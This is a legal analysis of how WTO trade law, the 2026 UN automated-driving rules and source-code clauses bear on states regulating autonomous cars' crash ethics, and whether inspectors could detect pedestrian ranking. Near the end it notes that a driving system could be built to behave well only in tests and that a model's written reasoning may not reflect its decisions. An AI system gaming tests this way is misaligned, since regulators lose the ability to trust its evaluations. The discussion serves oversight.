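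Article 2.2 is more favourable to China than GATT in one respect, because the complaining state must prove that the rule restricts trade more than necessary, whereas under GATT Article XX the defending state must prove necessity. But the word "legitimate" in Article 2.2 could be a problem for China. In US–Tuna II (2012), a dispute about "dolphin-safe" labels, the Appellate Body took it to mean lawful, justifiable or proper. A panel that found ranking people by credit score repugnant might use this wording to reject the aim altogether. No WTO adjudicator has yet rejected a moral aim in this way, and a panel would be much less likely to do so for the age rule.

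### Do the UN rules of 2026 set a standard for crash ethics?

Article 2.4 requires states to base their rules on international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the state's aim. Lin thought this duty would restrict states only weakly, since standards on crash ethics "remain far out of reach".

When the 2026 vehicle rules arrived, the closest candidate was ISO's *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), a guidance document on the ethics of Level 5 vehicles. It discusses what designers should consider but sets no requirements for the outcome of an ethical decision. Its introduction describes it as a framework for developing a future standard. ISO also wants driving policies to follow globally shared ethical beliefs while allowing for local differences, which does not resolve Lin's problem.

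On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, carmakers had feared that other countries might block vehicles developed for one market. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the two texts share their technical basis but differ in legal force. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty system that includes the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada, and serves as a template for national rules.

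In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the new framework to take effect in about a month. The United Nations' formal notice for Regulation 185 (2026), dated 30 July, sets a later date. Countries have six months to object, and unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. The global regulation needed only the vote to become official, but no country has to apply it directly. Each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, or to explain in writing why it cannot, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator.

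Both texts rely on a safety case, which is a manufacturer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is acceptably safe. The manufacturer must show that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful person. It must also run an audited safety management system, test the car in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and keep monitoring it after sale. The car must record safety-related data. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the January draft of the global regulation sets no numerical performance standard.

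Sidley quotes the draft as saying that when a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". A manufacturer can comply by having the car brake hard, without comparing anyone's worth. Neither Sidley nor Inside Global Tech mentions any rule on whom the car should spare. Lin's forecast therefore holds up for the choice between victims, although governments agreed sooner than his chapter might have led readers to expect on how to show that a system is safe.

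The instruction could still conflict with China's rule, because a car that hits three labourers to spare one senior official does little to reduce the severity of the crash. In EC–Sardines (2002), a dispute over which fish a seller may call sardines, the Appellate Body held that a state has not used a standard as a basis for its rule if the two contradict. China could respond that the UN text is inappropriate for its moral aim. Under the same ruling, the EU would have to prove that the text is appropriate, which would be difficult because the text does not pursue that aim. Article 2.4 alone would probably not defeat either Chinese rule.

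At a session in January 2026, China's representative described a national regulation based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley points out that the 1998 agreement lets governments keep more stringent rules. But ranking by status is a different requirement from reducing severity, and it is hard to see as a stricter version of it.

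Japan and South Korea could face a tighter limit than WTO law if they apply Regulation 185. They would have to recognise another country's approval of a car, and could not easily turn the car away because they dislike how it behaves in a crash. They might try to get around this by putting their moral rule into their road code, because the car's driving system must obey traffic law. Nobody has tested whether they could then keep out an approved car.

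### Keeping out foreign software without mentioning morals

The United States has excluded some foreign driving software, citing national security rather than public morals. A Commerce Department rule that took effect in March 2025 bars automated driving software from developers under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction, starting with vehicles of model year 2027. The rule also covers software that connects cars to outside networks and, from model year 2030, the hardware that connects them. The stated concerns include the risk that a foreign government could collect data from cars or take control of them.

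GATT deals with security separately, in Article XXI, which lets a state take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in circumstances such as war or another emergency in international relations. WTO panels have held since 2019 that they may check whether such circumstances exist, while the United States maintains that only the state concerned can judge. A Chinese developer cannot satisfy the American rule by changing how its cars behave, whereas the German carmaker in Lin's hypothetical could adapt by writing a crash algorithm for China.

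## May a state demand the source code, and would seeing it help?

If the German carmaker writes a crash algorithm for China, Chinese officials will still have to check that the car ranks pedestrians as the rule requires. Lin expects a government in this position to demand the source code (the program as engineers write it) and the data used to train the system.

### Why firms keep driving software secret

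Other kinds of intellectual property protect a driving system poorly. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017), copyright covers a program's code but not the ideas and methods behind it, so a rival who understood the method could write another program that does the same thing. Copyright in a collection of data covers the selection and arrangement, but not the data themselves. A patent protects a method, but the owner has to publish it, and the protection usually ends after twenty years. Lin reports that firms tend to keep their code and training data as trade secrets instead.

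Road-test data may be a more valuable secret than source code. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, describe it as an essential competitive asset that simulation cannot fully replace. They still want governments to make firms share safety data through a trusted body, because the public bears the risk of the tests. American makers of medical devices already have to report deaths and serious malfunctions to their regulator, which publishes the reports.

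### What does TRIPS protect?

Article 39.2 of TRIPS sets three conditions for protecting undisclosed information. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Driving code on a firm's restricted servers would easily qualify. So would a large set of training data, even if it includes some public street scenes, because the collection as a whole can be secret.

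Owners must be able to stop others from disclosing, acquiring or using such information without consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A footnote gives breach of contract, breach of confidence and inducement to breach as examples. Businesses do these things to one another, and a regulator that openly asks for code under a published law does not seem to be doing any of them.

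Lin is more cautious. He accepts that Article 39 does not expressly forbid laws that compel disclosure, but doubts that all of them would be lawful. He points out that the negotiators rejected an American proposal to list theft, bribery and espionage as dishonest practices. The rejection shows they disagreed about how to describe wrongdoing, but it has little bearing on government orders to disclose.

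Lin also relies on Articles 7 and 8, which set out the aims and principles of TRIPS. Article 7 calls for a balance of rights and obligations, and Article 8.1 allows measures necessary to promote the public interest in vital sectors. Lin leaves out the end of Article 8.1, which requires such measures to be consistent with the rest of TRIPS. This makes the regulating state's position look stronger than it is, because a state cannot use Article 8.1 to excuse a breach of Article 39. He also makes the state's position look weaker than it is by writing that the measures must not "unreasonably restrain trade". In Article 8.2, that phrase describes practices that states may act against, not a limit on the states themselves.

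The state has a better argument in Article 39.3, which Lin does not discuss. When governments require secret test data before approving new medicines or farm chemicals, the article obliges them to protect the data against unfair commercial use. The drafters evidently assumed that a government may demand secrets as a condition of sale. But they wrote no equivalent protection for carmakers, who would have to rely on Article 39.2 if officials leaked their code.

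When Lin wrote, there was no case law on Article 39, and no WTO panel appears to have ruled since then on when a regulator may demand a trade secret. The EU had already invoked the article, though, arguing in a revised request for consultations, *China – Certain Measures on the Transfer of Technology* (2019), that China's rules on technology contracts breached Articles 39.1 and 39.2. One rule let a joint venture in China keep using imported technology after the agreement to transfer it had expired. The EU's later cases have been about patents. It did not cite Article 39 in the case that arbitrators decided in July 2025, according to the list of provisions in *Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights*, from the US trade representative's office.

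The closest precedent is the WTO dispute *Australia – Tobacco Plain Packaging*. Article 39.1 of TRIPS refers to Article 10bis of the Paris Convention, which requires states to protect firms against unfair competition. According to the WTO's summary, the panel found that the complainants had not shown that Australia's plain packaging law compelled companies to commit acts of unfair competition.

On that approach, a state could probably order a software firm to show its own code. An order to a carmaker that buys its software from a supplier is riskier. The carmaker might have to break its contract to obey, and breach of contract is one of the examples in the footnote to Article 39.

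China faces a further limit that Lin does not mention. When it joined the WTO in 2001, it promised not to require technology transfer as a condition for permission to import or invest. The European Union also relied on this promise to challenge rules that required makers of electric cars to "understand and master" the relevant technologies and to keep databases of drawings and specifications in China. China could answer that officials who inspect code don't transfer it to anyone, but only if they keep it to themselves.

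### Lin's expert committee

Lin's compromise addresses this worry. An expert committee would review only the essential material and certify the system, and officials could not pass on what they had seen. The demand would go only to the firms that program the ethical decisions, so a carmaker would not have to disclose its supplier's secrets.

Lin takes the idea of the committee from the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who argues for "qualified transparency". In a 2010 article on search engines and internet providers, Pasquale wanted experts to inspect the companies' secret methods on the public's behalf without publishing them. In support of his ban on sharing, Lin cites accusations that Chinese officials used approval procedures to obtain foreign firms' source code and technical data, which they could then pass to local competitors. Committee members could also leak secrets, because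 the people best able to understand driving software often work for a rival or may join one later.

Lin warns that other states may fiercely challenge compulsory disclosure as unnecessary under the TBT Agreement, but he does not discuss the agreement's rules on checking compliance. When a state checks whether a product meets its technical regulations, Article 5.2 allows it to ask only for the information it needs to assess compliance and set fees. The state must also protect the confidentiality of that information. These rules fit a demand for source code much better than Article 39 does, and they support Lin's narrow version of it. They also make the usefulness of the code a legal question, because a state may demand the code only if it would help assess the car.

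Once the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, Article 74 will let regulators see the source code of such a system if they need it to assess compliance and if tests and documents have proved insufficient. They will have to keep the code confidential. Lin's committee, by contrast, would see the code from the start.

But Article 74 does not apply to the approval of cars. The Act leaves that to the EU's existing vehicle law and requires the Commission to take the Act's standards into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The existing law already gives regulators more access. Regulation 2018/858, which the EU adopted after Volkswagen's emissions scandal, lets approval authorities see the software and algorithms they consider necessary. The EU would therefore find it awkward to argue that TRIPS forbids China from demanding the same access.

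### Source-code clauses in newer agreements

Some trade agreements contain a source-code clause, which bars governments from demanding a foreign firm's source code as a condition of market access. Lin cites Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a trade pact whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and, since 2024, the United Kingdom. The clause covers only mass-market software and products that contain it. That probably includes the software in cars sold to consumers, but perhaps not software that a robotaxi company writes for its own fleet. Governments may still require a firm to modify its code to comply with the law. A CPTPP member could therefore order a carmaker to change its crash algorithm, but would have trouble demanding access to the revised code.

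The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) gives regulators more freedom. Article 19.16 protects algorithms as well as the code that expresses them, but it lets a regulator obtain both for a specific investigation, inspection or examination, with safeguards against leaks. It is unclear whether a routine check of every new model would count as "specific". The EU's agreement with New Zealand, in force since 2024, removes this doubt. It lets regulators see code before or after a product goes on sale to check whether it complies with the law, including laws on discrimination and bias. That exception would easily cover Lin's committee.

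The CPTPP and the USMCA also apply the public-morals exception from GATS to their digital chapters. A state that broke the source-code clause could invoke this exception, but would have to show that it needed the code to protect public morals.

Lin expected pressure for stronger protection of source code to grow. In October 2023, however, the United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in the WTO's talks on electronic commerce, saying it wanted to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. The text the negotiators published in July 2024 has no such clause. But the United States' October 2025 trade agreement with Malaysia bars Malaysia from making access to source code a condition of doing business there.

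No such clause applies between China and the EU, so the German carmaker could not rely on one. China applied to join the CPTPP in 2021 and, if admitted, would owe this protection to Japanese carmakers.

### Would the code show anything?

*State v. Loomis*, the sentencing case that Lin had written about with Liu and Chen, illustrates the legal kind of black box. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, could not examine how a program had scored his risk of reoffending, because its maker treated the method as a trade secret. A court could have ordered the maker to disclose it. Sonia Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a wider pattern of American courts denying defendants the source code of software that produced evidence against them.

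A technical black box stays closed even after such an order, which is why Lin doubts that a state could prove disclosure necessary.

The legal reasoning is sound, and Article 5.2 of the TBT Agreement leads to the same result. The technical evidence is weaker. Lin quotes a 2004 paper on detecting deception in online messages to say that there is "no well-defined method" for easily interpreting how a network weighs its inputs. Two of his other sources on neural networks date from 1996.

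Later changes in driving systems seem to support him. In older designs, separate modules recognised objects, predicted their movements and planned the car's path, and engineers wrote much of the planning by hand. In an end-to-end system, a neural network learns to turn camera images directly into driving commands. Tesla introduced such a network for city streets in version 12 of its software and said it replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code.

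The source code of an end-to-end system mostly describes how to build, train and run the network. How the car behaves in a crash depends on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Lin lists algorithm designs, source code and training data as things a state might demand, but not the weights. Without them, an inspector does not have the system that drives the car.

But an inspector could still learn something from how the firm trained the network. Engineers choose the labels in the data, the crashes they simulate and the outcomes they penalise. A firm that wanted its car to rank pedestrians would probably have to label them by age or status, or penalise the system more for hitting some than others. An inspector could find such choices in the code and data, but would find it much harder to detect a bias that the network had picked up by accident.

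Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue more generally that people overstate technical opacity. Even if nobody can fully explain a system, its maker can disclose the characteristics of the training data and the main design parameters. They also argue that disclosure need not be all or nothing, since a firm can reveal different things to different audiences and in stages.

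Researchers can also look inside a network by training a small classifier, called a probe, to check whether the network's internal signals contain information about a pedestrian's age. The network may not use that information, so researchers can alter the signals and see whether the car's path changes. Probes need the network's weights, which Lin's list omits, and they can only check the scenes that researchers try. Some newer driving models, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 from 2025, produce a written account of their reasoning along with a planned path, but that account may not reflect what determined the path.

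### Testing the car instead

A regulator can also leave the network closed and test how the car behaves. The numbers in the following illustration are invented.

A laboratory builds 1,000 simulated scenes in which the car cannot avoid hitting one of two pedestrians. It runs each scene twice, changing only the age of the pedestrian on the left. She is 30 in one run and 75 in the other, with the same height, clothes and walking speed. The results are:

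- In 940 scenes, the car hits the same person both times.
- In 45 scenes, it hits the woman on the left only when she is 75.
- In 15 scenes, it hits her only when she is 30.

If age did not affect the car's decisions, the 60 scenes in which the outcome changed should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 45 to 15 would occur by chance only about once in 7,000 such tests.

A regulator enforcing a ban like Germany's on weighing lives by personal traits would have good reason to investigate this car. The car would fail Liu and Lin's rule that cars must spare the old, because it usually ignores age and otherwise tends to hit the older person. The laboratory could test Lin's status rule the same way, by changing only the credit score that the simulator sends to the car.

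With paired tests, a state can enforce a moral rule on a system that nobody can explain, so Lin's technical black box is much less of an obstacle. The tests also weaken the case for disclosure, because the EU could propose them under the necessity test as a less restrictive alternative to demanding the code. The carmaker could supply a sealed copy of its system, or run the tests on its own computers while officials watched.

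However, the tests cover only the situations their designers think of. A Google car once met a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom, and Goedicke and colleagues doubt that any plausible simulation would have included this. A network may also react differently to a computer-generated pensioner than to a real one. Age is hard to isolate too, because many older people walk slowly. If a laboratory keeps walking speed constant, it will not detect that a car puts slow walkers at greater risk.

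A difference in outcomes doesn't reveal its cause, either. In 2023, researchers at King's College London and Peking University found that pedestrian-detection software missed children more often than adults. A car with this fault might hit more children because it detects them too late, even if it doesn't rank people's lives. It is unclear whether a ban on weighing lives would cover such a fault.

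A dishonest firm could also design its system to behave well only in tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests and reduced emissions during them. Researchers found higher emissions when they measured the cars on real roads. Katyal recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers as a remedy for corporate secrecy. This could help here because an employee may know about a hidden rule that no test has triggered.

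These gaps are a state's best argument for seeing some of the code and data. Cofone and Strandburg propose that regulators begin with error rates, which firms can reveal without giving away trade secrets. If the rates differ sharply between groups, a firm would have to justify the difference and might have to disclose more.

In the illustration, the 45-to-15 split would give the regulator enough reason to ask how the firm had labelled pedestrians and what it had penalised in training. The firm could show this material to an expert committee like Lin's. A state that demanded all the code from every carmaker at the outset would find it much harder to prove that it needed the code.
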